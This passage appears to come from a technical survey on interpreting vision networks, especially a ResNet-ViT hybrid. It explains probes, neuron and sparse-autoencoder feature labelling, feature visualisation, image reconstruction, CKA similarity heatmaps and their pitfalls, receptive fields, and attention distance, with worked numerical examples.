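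*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. A probe that looked highly selective by other evidence scored 74.48% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study. Control accuracy also depends on what the layer preserves, which is a serious problem for claims about depth. If late blocks discard the fine detail that distinguishes one group of squares from another, control accuracy falls with depth, and selectivity can rise even when the property is getting harder to read. In the invented example, if the control scored 70% after stage 1 and 20% after block 12, selectivity for edge orientation would rise from 24 to 38 while accuracy fell from 94% to 58%. It is safer to use selectivity to choose the size of the probe, and to plot the two accuracies separately when comparing layers.

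*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The number is higher when a probe needs many examples or a complicated set of weights to predict well. The measure therefore includes how hard the labels are to extract, so the result depends less on choosing the right probe size. Another way to avoid the problem is to skip the classifier and check whether an image's nearest neighbours in a layer share its colours.

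### Wide layers and inherited information

Long activation vectors make it easy for a probe to memorise its training images. The flower dataset that Odonnat and colleagues used has only 1,020 training images, while the vector inside a ViT-B's MLP has 3,072 numbers, so a probe could score perfectly on those images without learning anything that generalises. The penalty on large weights helps, but the strength λ that suits a vector of 256 numbers may not suit one of 3,072. Using the same λ for the whole curve can therefore favour some recording points. It is fairer to choose λ separately at each point, using images set aside for this purpose.

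Because skip connections carry information forward, a probe that succeeds after block 10 may be reading information that was already present much earlier in the network. A quick check within the twelve blocks is to train a probe on the residual stream after block 2 and apply it, unchanged, after block 10. If it still works, the blocks in between have left that part of the stream largely unchanged. If it fails but a newly trained probe succeeds, the information is still available but in a different form. The check doesn't work across the convolutional stages, because their vectors have different lengths.

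### Labelling single neurons

A probe can only detect properties that researchers thought to test for. In feature labelling, researchers instead start from a unit in the layer and try to describe whatever activates it.

Dorszewski and colleagues, whose study of colour and object words in four ViTs came up earlier, used a method called CLIP-Dissect. It relies on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, which can score how well a word fits an image. The first step is to score each of the 20,000 words against each of 113,305 images. The second is to record how strongly each image activates each neuron. Every neuron then gets the word with the highest value of

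log E[p(word | images that activate the neuron)] − λ log p(word)

The first term is high when the word fits the images that activate the neuron most strongly. The second term lowers the score of words that fit almost any image, so "photo" is unlikely to score highest.

In the first block of the supervised ViT, 19 neurons received the label "green". In most of the networks, each early block had fewer than 100 different labels and each late block had about twice as many. Late blocks could hold a greater variety of information, but the difference could also come from the vocabulary used for the labels. English has many common words for animals but almost none for an edge tilted by 30 degrees, so neurons that respond to different angles might all be labelled "striped".

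Dorszewski and colleagues also labelled neurons in a ResNet-50 at five depths and found a similar progression from colours through textures to objects. In the middle layers, the ResNet had more neurons with texture labels, while the ViTs had more with labels for objects and living things. Joining the first half of the ResNet curve to the second half of the ViT curve would only be a guess at a hybrid's profile, because the two parts of a hybrid train together and each can adapt to the other.

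The labels can also be wrong. In the CLIP-Dissect user study, roughly 55–80% of descriptions fitted, and 20–30% of neurons had no simple description. Because Dorszewski and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each layer, they kept a similar number of neurons from every block, so their results can't show whether some blocks are harder to describe than others.

### Labelling features from sparse autoencoders

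Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find more specific units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vector x from a few directions in a large learned collection. It first computes z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), where TopK keeps the k largest entries of a long vector and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds x as W_dec z + b. Each nonzero entry of z, called a feature, adds its own direction to the sum.

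The researchers trained these autoencoders on the residual stream of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2 (a vision transformer trained without labels), and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They labeled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total, by looking at the images that activated each feature most, the exact patches and the classes involved. In a separate blind test, people rated 640 displays per layer, some for features and some for ordinary neurons, as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer.

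The annotations show a gradual shift from colours and lines in early layers to object parts and whole objects in later ones. The second layer had curve features, each for a particular angle, and the sixth had a feature that responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. Features linked across successive layers often had similar directions, which fits the idea that skip connections carry them forward.

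Interpretability was lowest in the middle layers. Some features there responded to the gap between two objects or to vanishing points in perspective, and were hard to recognise. Human labels are least reliable in these layers, which are usually said to hold parts and shapes. Because annotators can recognise an ear more easily than a gap, a chart of labelled features may overstate how much of a middle layer is devoted to parts.

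This study and Dorszewski and colleagues' found the same broad trend using different units and different ways of naming them, so the trend is unlikely to be just a product of one method. Neither the annotations nor the neuron labels show that colour information disappears from the late layers.

### Drawing what activates a unit

Feature visualisation creates an image for a unit instead of choosing one from a dataset. It starts from noise and changes the pixels, step by step, in whichever direction increases the unit's activation f:

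x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

where η sets the size of each step. Left to itself, this tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing to a person. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, reduce the noise by adjusting the image's frequencies instead of its pixels, and by randomly shifting, scaling and rotating it between steps. In the first two layers of a ViT-B/16 they got dots, lines and stripes. By layer 5 the patterns were more complex and spread over the whole image. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, the pictures went from edges through grids and honeycombs to shapes like fur, eyes and flowers.

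The clarity of feature visualizations depends heavily on which units are visualized. When Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, visualized the queries, keys and values of a ViT-B/16, the images were mostly noise and looked much the same at every depth. The output of the MLP's non-linear step gave much clearer images, going from edges and textures to parts and objects. Odonnat and colleagues' probes also did best on this output, which suggests that it separates different kinds of information more cleanly than the residual stream does.

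Ghiasi and colleagues also mapped where in a photograph each unit was active. For example, a unit in layer 5 responded to the gravel around a lizard but not to the lizard. Most units stayed local in this way until the last layer, where activity spread almost evenly over the image. They tested this by applying the classifier trained on the class token to individual image tokens after the last block. It was right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the normal network, even though many of those tokens correspond to patches of background. A probe for the edges in one patch may therefore do badly after block 12 because the last block mixed the tokens, rather than because edge information faded gradually.

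Like Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, these images show only what a unit responds to most, so they are a weak test of whether low-level detail survives. A unit that responds most to dogs may still respond slightly differently to brown and black dogs, and that difference may be enough for a probe to recover the color.

### Rebuilding the image

Reconstruction tests survival more directly, by training a second network, the decoder, to recover the original image from a layer. In the version by Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, the vision network E stays frozen while the decoder R learns to minimise the average squared error

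‖i − R(E(i))‖²

over 115,000 photographs i. The decoder has four transformer blocks followed by layers that enlarge the grid back to full size. Older methods for convolutional networks searched for a new image whose activations matched those of the original, which took many steps per image.

Allakhverdov and colleagues read only the final layer and found that it still held a good deal of colour information. They compared the activations of normal photographs with those of copies with red and blue swapped, and fitted a matrix Q that maps the first set to the second. The same Q applies at every position, preserves vector lengths and, like the colour swap, undoes itself when applied twice. When they applied Q to a normal photograph's activations and ran the decoder, it produced the photograph with red and blue swapped. This is strong evidence that colour information survives to the end of these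 networks in a form that a linear operation can change.

Without a check like this, a good reconstruction can be misleading. The decoder learns from ordinary photographs that grass is green, so it could colour a lawn correctly even if the layer encoded only the category "lawn". That learned association would not help it reproduce the colours of an image in which they had been swapped. Fine texture needs a similar check, for instance using images with textures pasted onto the wrong objects.

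The measure of reconstruction quality also has to suit the question. To compare networks, Allakhverdov and colleagues ran the original and the reconstruction through CLIP or a similar network and measured how closely the outputs matched. This is a reasonable test of overall content, but two pictures of the same dog could score well even if the fur texture differed. A test of low-level information should measure errors in colour and fine detail directly. Squared error also favours blur, because a decoder that can't determine where a hair lies minimises its expected error by averaging the possibilities. Blur therefore shows that this decoder couldn't recover the detail, but the layer may still contain it.

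To plot reconstruction quality against depth, one would train a decoder of the same capacity at each recording point. In R50+ViT-B/16, the early points have an advantage because their arrays are larger. The stage 1 output contains over five times as many numbers as the image, the stage 3 output contains about a third more, and the tokens contain the same number as the image. Some loss of quality with depth might come from the shrinking arrays, so comparison with an untrained copy of the network is essential.

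### Crossing from convolution to tokens

The projection in R50+ViT-B/16 shortens each vector from 1,024 numbers to 768, so at least 256 independent directions in the channels have no effect on the tokens. A texture probe could score lower after the projection because some texture information lay along those directions. If refitting the probe with other settings ruled out a fitting problem, the drop would be a real finding about this hybrid.

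A channel's label does not carry over to the token dimension with the same index. Channel 40 after stage 3, for example, has no particular connection with dimension 40 of the tokens, because each token dimension is a weighted mix of all 1,024 channels. Zhu and Cangelosi treat a token dimension, summed over all tokens, as the counterpart of a convolutional channel, which still works for visualizing either one. Directions are easier to trace from channels to tokens. If d is the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature in the channels and P is the projection matrix, the feature's direction in the tokens is exactly Pd. One can then check whether an autoencoder trained on the tokens finds a similar direction, and whether annotators who don't know about the match describe both features in the same way.

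The sign of an activation also means something different in convolutional and transformer layers. Each stage of a standard ResNet ends by setting negative values to zero, so an inactive channel has the value 0. In a transformer token, a strongly negative value may carry as much information as a strongly positive one. Labels based only on the images with the strongest positive activations would describe half of what such a value represents. Labelling the images with the most negative activations as well would cover the other half.

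The network adds position vectors to the tokens immediately after the projection, so probes can easily read location from them. The control with random labels for each position is most useful here. If the control's score jumps at the same point as the score for "grass", the transformer part may have contributed only the position vectors so far. A probe for a relation such as "same" or "different" has to receive the tokens of both objects.

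This hybrid may be less sensitive than a pure ViT to how a shape lines up with the patch grid. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a first-layer feature that detects L-shaped corners only when they line up with the grid. It misses corners that fall across several patches, because each patch becomes a token separately. In R50+ViT-B/16, neighbouring positions after stage 3 draw on overlapping areas of the image, so a single token can still capture a whole corner that lies on a border. Shifting an image a few pixels at a time and recording the probe's accuracy would test this. There is little direct evidence from hybrids for any of the methods in this section. Ghiasi and colleagues included CoaT, which combines convolution with attention, among the 38 networks they visualised, but they wanted to check that the method works on many designs, not to find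 out which part of a hybrid holds what information.

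## Comparing layers with one another: representation similarity

Representation similarity compares two layers directly, whereas probes, labels and reconstructions examine one layer at a time. The same images go through both layers, and the score is high if images that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. Computing the score for every pair of layers gives a map of where the arrangement of images changes. The map can provide evidence for or against a border after, say, block 4, but it can't show which level of information lies on either side.

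### From two layers to one number

The usual score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Suppose X holds one layer's activations for n images, with a row for each image and a column for each number the layer produces, and Y holds another layer's activations for the same images. The rows of X and Y correspond, but the columns don't, and the two matrices may have different numbers of columns. Kornblith and colleagues therefore first compared the images with one another within each layer, an idea they borrowed from neuroscience.

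1. Subtract each column's mean, so that every column averages 0 over the images.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Both are n × n, and each entry is the dot product of two images' vectors.
3. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L and add up the products. The sum is large if the same pairs of images are alike in both layers.
4. Divide by the size of K and the size of L, so that a layer compared with itself scores 1.

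In one line,

CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

and the lowest possible value is 0.

Here are four images and two invented layers, one with two numbers per image and one with three. Every column already averages 0.

| Image | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow ball | (2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Yellow cube | (2, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Blue ball | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| Blue cube | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) |

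K and L have 16 entries each, but only four different values, because the dot product depends only on what the two images share. Each value appears four times.

| Pair of images | Entry of K (layer A) | Entry of L (layer B) |
|---|---|---|
| An image with itself | 5 | 3 |
| Same colour, different shape | 3 | −1 |
| Same shape, different colour | −3 | 1 |
| Nothing in common | −5 | −3 |

The products add up to 4 × (15 − 3 − 3 + 15) = 96. The squares add up to 272 for K and 80 for L, so CKA = 96 / √(272 × 80) ≈ 0.65.

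A linear probe could read both colour and shape from either layer without error. CKA is below 1 because colour dominates layer A and shape dominates layer B. If the first number in each layer stood for shape and the rest for colour, the calculation would be the same and CKA would still be 0.65. CKA therefore shows that the arrangement changed between A and B, but not whether the dominant property changed from colour to shape or from shape to colour.

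### What the score ignores

Rotating all of a layer's vectors together or reordering the columns leaves the dot products unchanged, so CKA stays the same. Multiplying the whole layer by 10 makes every entry of K 100 times larger, but step 4 cancels this. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

A measure could also ignore such stretching, since the next layer's weights could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any such measure gives the same result for every layer that has at least as many numbers per image as there are images, provided the images' vectors are linearly independent. R50+ViT-B/16 has at least 150,528 numbers per image at every stage and block, so with 10,000 images every cell of the map would have the same value.

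CKA can compare a convolutional array with a set of tokens because it converts each into an n × n matrix, however many numbers each has per image. The class token is left out, as it is when probes are used across the boundary between convolution and transformer. Flattening the arrays is better than averaging over positions, because averaging could make two photographs of the same dog look alike even if the dog is on the left in one and on the right in the other.

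The position vectors that the network adds before block 1 do not affect the flattened comparison, because they are the same for every image and step 1 removes them. The projection to tokens can lower the score, because it stretches some directions and drops others. A border at the projection may therefore come from this matrix multiplication alone.

Very wide layers cause two problems. First, storing stage 1 activations for 10,000 images takes about 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) computes the sums in small batches and averages them. Second, the plain formula overestimates similarity when there are far more numbers than images. Even two layers of random noise would score close to 1, because very long random vectors are nearly at right angles, so each image resembles only itself in both layers. An unbiased version of the formula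 corrects this, and it can be used with the batch method.

### How to read a heatmap

A CKA heatmap has the network's layers along both axes, from input to output, and shows each pair's score as brightness. The diagonal is always 1. A bright square on the diagonal represents consecutive layers that arrange the images in much the same way, and the square's edge marks where the arrangement changes quickly. If brightness fades evenly away from the diagonal, the arrangement changes at a steady rate. A map that is bright nearly everywhere suggests that each layer alters its input only a little.

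The size of a square depends on the number of layers recorded. With eight recording points per transformer block and one per residual unit, the transformer part of the example network would fill 96 rows and the convolutional part 16. The kind of recording point also affects the pattern. In a 62-layer ResNet, Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern, because activations after a skip addition resembled one another while those inside a unit did not. When they plotted the two kinds separately, layers at the same grid size were more similar to one another than to layers at other sizes.

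Bright squares in the heatmap can also mean that layers do nothing useful. When Kornblith and colleagues made a plain convolutional network eight times deeper, more than half of its layers closely resembled the last one. Probe accuracy stopped rising before the halfway point, and the network did worse than shallower versions. From the heatmap alone, they could not have told whether the later layers were idle or making slow, steady improvements.

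There is good evidence that CKA detects real differences between layers at different depths. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a convolutional network from different random starts, then matched each layer of one copy to its most similar layer in another. With CKA, the matched layer was at the same depth 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA, an older measure.

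### ResNets have stages and Vision Transformers mostly don't

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) made the comparison that most later work refers to. They used two ResNets and several Vision Transformers, mostly trained on about 300 million images. They computed CKA on 10,240 images at a time and averaged the results over 20 repeats.

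The ResNet maps split into clear stages, with low similarity scores between early and late layers. The ViT maps were much more uniform, with high scores even between early and late layers. Raghu and colleagues attribute much of this uniformity to skip connections. When they trained ViTs without skip connections in one block, the map split at that block.

They then compared every layer of a ResNet with every layer of a ViT:

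| Part of the ResNet | Most similar part of the ViT |
|---|---|
| Lower half | About the lowest quarter |
| Upper half | About the next third |
| None | Final third |

The fractions are approximate and don't cover a twelfth of the ViT. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the final third has no good match because those layers mainly work on the class token, which a ResNet lacks. The mismatch may be weaker in smaller models. Raghu and colleagues described the upper layers of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 as most similar to each other.

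The match between the first quarter of a ViT's layers and the first half of a ResNet's shows only that these layers arrange images in similar ways. It doesn't show that they extract low-level information, because the match would look the same if both already represented object parts.

The match also depends on training data. Zhu, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets*, trained a six-block ViT and a ResNet-18 from scratch on images of 32 × 32 pixels. On the object photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the pattern disappeared, and the ViT was much less accurate than the ResNet (81.4% against 92.8% on CIFAR-10). On photographs of house numbers, where both networks reached about 95%, part of the pattern remained. This small study tested only one ViT design, but it is a good reason not to treat the fractions as constants of the two architectures. *Objective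 drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the training objective matters more than architecture for whether similarities between models carry over from one dataset to another.

### What a hybrid's heatmap should look like

Suppose the convolutional part of R50+ViT-B/16 does the work that the lowest layers do in a pure ViT. The hybrid's own map should then have a bright square for each of the three stages, followed by one large, nearly uniform square for the twelve blocks. The end of stage 3 should resemble the early blocks more than stage 1 does. With invented numbers, part of the map might look like this:

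| | Stage 2, start | Stage 2, end | Stage 3, start | Stage 3, end | Block 2 | Block 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2, start | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Stage 2, end | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Stage 3, start | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Stage 3, end | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Block 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
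| Block 11 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

This map would fit the hypothesis but hardly test it, because stages and skip connections could produce the same squares whatever the convolutions had replaced. Comparing the hybrid with a pure ViT-B/16 is a better test. In a standard ResNet-50, stage 3 ends after 13 of the 16 residual units, about 80% through the network. If the upper half of the ResNet spreads evenly over the next third of the ViT, that point corresponds to about 45% of the ViT's depth, between blocks 5 and 6. The hybrid's block 1 should therefore resemble a middle block of the pure ViT. If each hybrid block instead resembles the pure ViT block with the same number, the convolutions have added a step without replacing any.

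Even if the prediction held, the hybrid would have twelve blocks left where the pure ViT has six or seven. Its blocks might change the arrangement more slowly, or they might do something the ViT's blocks don't. We would need a probe to tell which.

*On Efficient Transformer-Based Image Pre-training for Low-Level Vision* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2021) includes CKA maps of EDT, a hybrid that restores images instead of classifying them. EDT has a few convolutional layers at each end and transformer blocks in between, with attention limited to windows of the image. When EDT was trained to enlarge small images or remove rain streaks, its map had roughly four squares of similar layers: one for the first convolutions, two for the transformer blocks and one for the final convolutions. When it was trained to remove noise, the map had three squares, with a single one for nearly all the transformer blocks.

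In EDT, one border coincides with the switch between convolution and attention. The other lies among the transformer blocks and appears only for some tasks. It also moved when Li and colleagues pre-trained the enlarging network on several related tasks, so that the earlier of the two transformer squares grew and the later one shrank. This is evidence against inferring layer roles from an architecture diagram. It provides little evidence about categories or relations, because a network that outputs an image has to keep fine detail to the end.

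Scores across the switch from convolution to transformer need particular care. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity of layers of different types, citing *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), where scores clustered by architecture. Those clusters could reflect real differences between the networks, so they don't prove that CKA is at fault. The 2023 paper still adopts a sensible rule, which is to compare scores only between pairs that combine the same types of layer. The score of stage 1 and block 1 can be compared with that of stage 3 and block 1, because both pairs match a convolutional stage with a transformer block. But a lower score for stage 3 and block 1 than for stages 2 and 3 wouldn't show that more happens at the switch.

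### A few images or a few directions can decide the score

Suppose two layers are identical except that one image's vector x has moved a very long way in the second. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out the limit. For a single moved image it is

CKA → 1/(n − 1) · ‖x‖² / mean‖x‖² · √D

where the lengths are those before the move and D is the effective number of directions over which the layer's variance spreads. With 10,000 images, D = 100 and an image of typical length, CKA falls to about 0.001, although 9,999 images haven't moved.

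Davari and colleagues also tried this on a trained convolutional network. They took the representations of 10,000 images at the last layer before the output and moved one class away from the others, in a direction that kept the boundaries between classes intact. CKA between the original and altered representations soon fell to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier could still classify both with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's representation had the same effect, but it had to be moved much farther.

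A few images can also raise the similarity score. Davari and colleagues cite work by Thao Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith, who found that the large bright squares across the late layers in similarity maps of very wide or deep networks came from a few dominant images with similar characteristics. A square on a hybrid network's map could have the same cause.

The opposite problem is that changes in weak directions barely affect CKA. In a layer like A in which colour is three times as strong as shape, the yellow ball is (3, 1). Deleting the shape column makes shape impossible to read, but the CKA between the old and new layers is still 9/√82, or 0.994. Squaring increases the imbalance, because colour has 9 times the variance of shape but 81 times the weight in the sum of squares.

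Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, also found that CKA is insensitive to the loss of low-variance directions, this time in the last layer of BERT, a language transformer. They deleted directions from that layer, lowest variance first, until its CKA distance from the original exceeded the distance between two training runs. By then they had deleted 97% of the directions, and a probe's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. In a hybrid, information about texture or colour could therefore be lost between two blocks with high CKA similarity if it lay in low-variance directions.

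### Similarity and behaviour

Davari and colleagues then changed whole CKA heatmaps by training a convolutional network further, aiming to keep its outputs the same while bringing its heatmap close to a chosen target. The original network was 85.9% accurate. A version whose layers all resembled one another reached 85.5%, and one whose layers were as dissimilar as possible reached 85.4%. They also produced heatmaps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a carrot, at similar accuracy. In an eight-block ViT, making the blocks similar lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, but making them dissimilar lowered it by 3.5.

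In one of the altered networks, training had pushed part of a single class far from the rest, much as in the calculation above. CKA correctly registered a change in the activations, but the change made little difference to the answers, so neither uniformity nor sharp stages can be necessary for good classification. Davari and colleagues say they don't want to cast doubt on CKA in general, because ordinary training need not produce such shifts. They advise caution mainly where the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with many public sets of weights.

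High similarity scores in early layers are also weak evidence of shared features. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with an untrained one and with one that had memorised random labels. The early layers had fairly high CKA in both comparisons, although their filters looked very different and probes did not perform equally well on them. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks. The studies differed in design, so it is safest to measure this baseline on the hybrid being studied.

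Ding and colleagues tested more broadly whether CKA similarity tracks function. They took the layer with the best probe accuracy and checked whether layers with lower CKA similarity to it also had lower probe accuracy. For BERT, the rank correlation was about 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match in order). For a small ResNet, it was 0.51 with one set of probe images and 0.37 with another. For ResNets from different training runs, compared on corrupted photographs, it was only 0.04. CKA is thus more useful for comparing depths, as a heatmap does, than for predicting which of several trained networks will stay accurate on corrupted images.

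Ding and colleagues recommend the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. In the example with the deleted shape column, this distance is 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 2, while CKA changes by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, it detected the change after 85% of the directions were removed. But it did no better than CKA on the ResNet's depths, and its correlation on corrupted photographs was 0.06. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, also reports mixed results, so it makes sense to use both CKA and the Procrustes distance.

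Model stitching tests function more directly. It feeds the output of one network's early layers into the late layers of another through a small trained connector and measures how well the combination performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds stitching results easier to interpret than CKA values, which have no intuitive meaning and can't be read as percentages.

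### Checking a border and naming its sides

A border on the hybrid's heatmap is more credible if it appears in several random halves of the images, remains after the images with the longest vectors are removed, also appears in the Procrustes distances, and is absent from an untrained copy. These checks do not identify what information the layers on either side of the border contain.

One way to find which property dominates a layer is to compare the layer with known labels instead of with another layer. For rendered images of yellow and blue objects, L can be a matrix with 1 for every pair of the same colour and −1 for every other pair. In the four-image example, layer A scores 0.97 against the colour matrix and 0.24 against the equivalent matrix for shape, while layer B scores 0.45 and 0.89, so colour dominates layer A and shape dominates layer B. This comparison still underrates properties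 that are weakly represented but still readable, so each side of the border also needs a probe.

CKA can also compare a layer with the input pixels. Raghu and colleagues computed it between single tokens in a ViT's final block and each patch of the input image. Tokens away from the image's edge were most similar to their own patch, whereas positions in a ResNet's last layers were about equally similar to patches over a wide area. The match between token and patch was much weaker in a ViT they trained to classify from the average of its tokens instead of a class token. A final-block token in the standard ViT therefore still varies with the content of its patch, but this comparison does not show whether that content is low-level, such as the colour of fur, or high-level, such as the fact that the fur belongs to a dog.

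## Measuring how far each block looks: receptive fields and attention distance

Designers describe convolution as local and attention as global. These descriptions are about distance, so they can be checked in pixels. Either description can be wrong, because a stack of convolutions can draw on an area wider than the whole image, and an attention head can put nearly all its weight on its own position.

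### How much of the image a convolution could use

The theoretical receptive field of a position is the area of the image that could influence its activations. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate its width by working backwards. Suppose one output depends on r_l neighbouring positions in the output of layer l, and that layer's filters are k_l wide and move s_l positions at a time. The output then depends on

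r_{l−1} = s_l · r_l + (k_l − s_l)

positions in the layer's input. Starting from a single output position and repeating this down to the pixels gives

r₀ = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_{l−1})

The product in brackets is the number of pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's input. Each layer widens the receptive field by k − 1 times that distance, so a 1 × 1 layer adds nothing. When skip connections create several paths through a network, its receptive field is the largest of the fields along those paths.

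Each residual unit of a ResNet-50 has one 3 × 3 layer between two 1 × 1 layers. The first 7 × 7 convolution gives a receptive field of 7 pixels and halves the grid. Pooling over 3 × 3 windows widens the field by two steps of 2 pixels, to 11, and halves the grid again. The three 3 × 3 layers in stage 1 each add two steps of 4 pixels, which widens the field to 35. If the first 3 × 3 layer of each later stage does the downsampling, that layer still works on the finer grid, so stage 2 adds 8 + 16 + 16 + 16 pixels.

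| Point in ResNet-50 | Pixels between positions | Receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Opening convolution | 2 | 7 |
| Pooling | 4 | 11 |
| Stage 1 | 4 | 35 |
| Stage 2 | 8 | 91 |
| Stage 3 | 16 | 267 |
| Stage 4 | 32 | 427 |

*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) gives the same receptive field of 427 pixels for the ResNet-50 in its hybrid. The total depends on where the downsampling happens. If the grid shrinks just before the first 3 × 3 layer of each stage, the receptive field is 483 pixels, the figure the *receptive field* library lists for its version of the network.

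After stage 3, the receptive field is already wider than a 224-pixel image. It grows to 363 pixels in R50+ViT-B/16, whose third stage has three extra units that each add 32 pixels. A token in the middle of the image can therefore depend on every pixel before any attention takes place, but a token in a corner misses the last 35 or so rows and columns because its field extends only about 181 pixels in each direction.

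### How much it does use

Pixels near the edge of the theoretical field usually have very little influence. For example, three one-dimensional layers with filters 3 wide and all weights equal have a field 7 pixels wide. From left to right, these pixels can affect the output by 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 different routes. With 30 such layers the field is 61 pixels wide, yet more than 95% of the routes start within 9 pixels of the centre.

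*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in many cases influence follows this kind of bell curve, a Gaussian. The effective receptive field, the area with noticeable influence, therefore fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. Skip connections should concentrate influence further. A route that takes every skip path through a ResNet-50 avoids all the 3 × 3 layers in the stages, so it covers only 11 pixels across even after stage 4.

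To measure the effective field, one calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change an activation:

R(x, y) = average over images of |∂a / ∂p(x, y)|

Here a is the activation at the chosen position and p(x, y) is the pixel at column x and row y. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) uses a variant that keeps only the positive gradients and sums them over enough images to give a clean map.

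Raghu and colleagues measured this at the central position of several layers in a ResNet and a ViT, averaging over channels and 32 random images. The ResNet's receptive fields were highly local and grew gradually with depth. The ViT's were larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the network, with a strong peak at the position's own patch. This peak was far weaker in the attention sublayers' output before the skip addition, so skip connections explain most of it.

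"Convolution is local" is therefore a reasonable description of these ResNets, even though their theoretical receptive fields are larger than the image. It is less certain for the convolutional part of a hybrid, which trains together with the attention blocks. Training them together could let the convolutional part stay more local than a ResNet that has to classify by itself, or it could make wider fields more useful. The gradient also measures only the effect of very small changes. An activation might barely respond when a pixel at the edge of its field gets slightly brighter, but respond strongly when the whole object there is covered.

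### Attention distance

Attention distance measures the reach of a single attention head. If aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and pᵢ and pⱼ are the centres of their positions in the image, the distance for token i is

dᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖

Averaging over all tokens and many images gives one number per head. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used 128 images, and Raghu and colleagues used 5,000. The class token has no position, so the calculation has to leave it out and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1.

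Suppose neighbouring tokens are 16 pixels apart, and a token's attention weights are 0.7 for itself, 0.2 for its right-hand neighbour and 0.1 for the next token along. Its attention distance is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.1 × 32 = 6.4 pixels. In R50+ViT-B/32, where tokens are 32 pixels apart, the same weights would give 12.8 pixels, so it is safer to compare networks with the same grid.

A head that gives every token the same weight, regardless of the image, has an average attention distance of about 116 pixels on a 14 × 14 grid covering a 224 × 224 pixel image. This distance is about 86 pixels for a token in the middle and 161 for one in a corner. A head with an average distance of 116 pixels might therefore be relating distant objects or just averaging the whole image.

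In pure ViTs, both studies found a mix of short-distance and long-distance heads in the lowest blocks, and almost only long-distance heads near the end of the network. *ConViT* (2021) averaged attention maps over 100 images and found a similar contrast in DeiT, another pure transformer. Most first-layer heads concentrated on the query token and its surroundings, while tenth-layer heads attended over long distances.

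Attention distance may not increase steadily with depth. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that it grew with depth for all heads. But in *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared ViTs trained in six ways and found more global heads in the first few layers, then a drop in distance around layers 3 to 6. After that, the pattern depended on the training objective.

### Entropy and offset

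Attention distance depends on both how widely a head spreads its attention and how far away that attention is centred. Two other measures help to separate these effects.

Attention entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread over the tokens:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log₂ aᵢⱼ

It is 0 bits when all the weight is on one token and 7.61 bits when it is spread equally over 196. Attention offset, which Walmer and colleagues introduced, is the distance from the token to the centre of its attention:

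oᵢ = ‖pᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ pⱼ‖

Here are four invented heads on the 14 × 14 grid:

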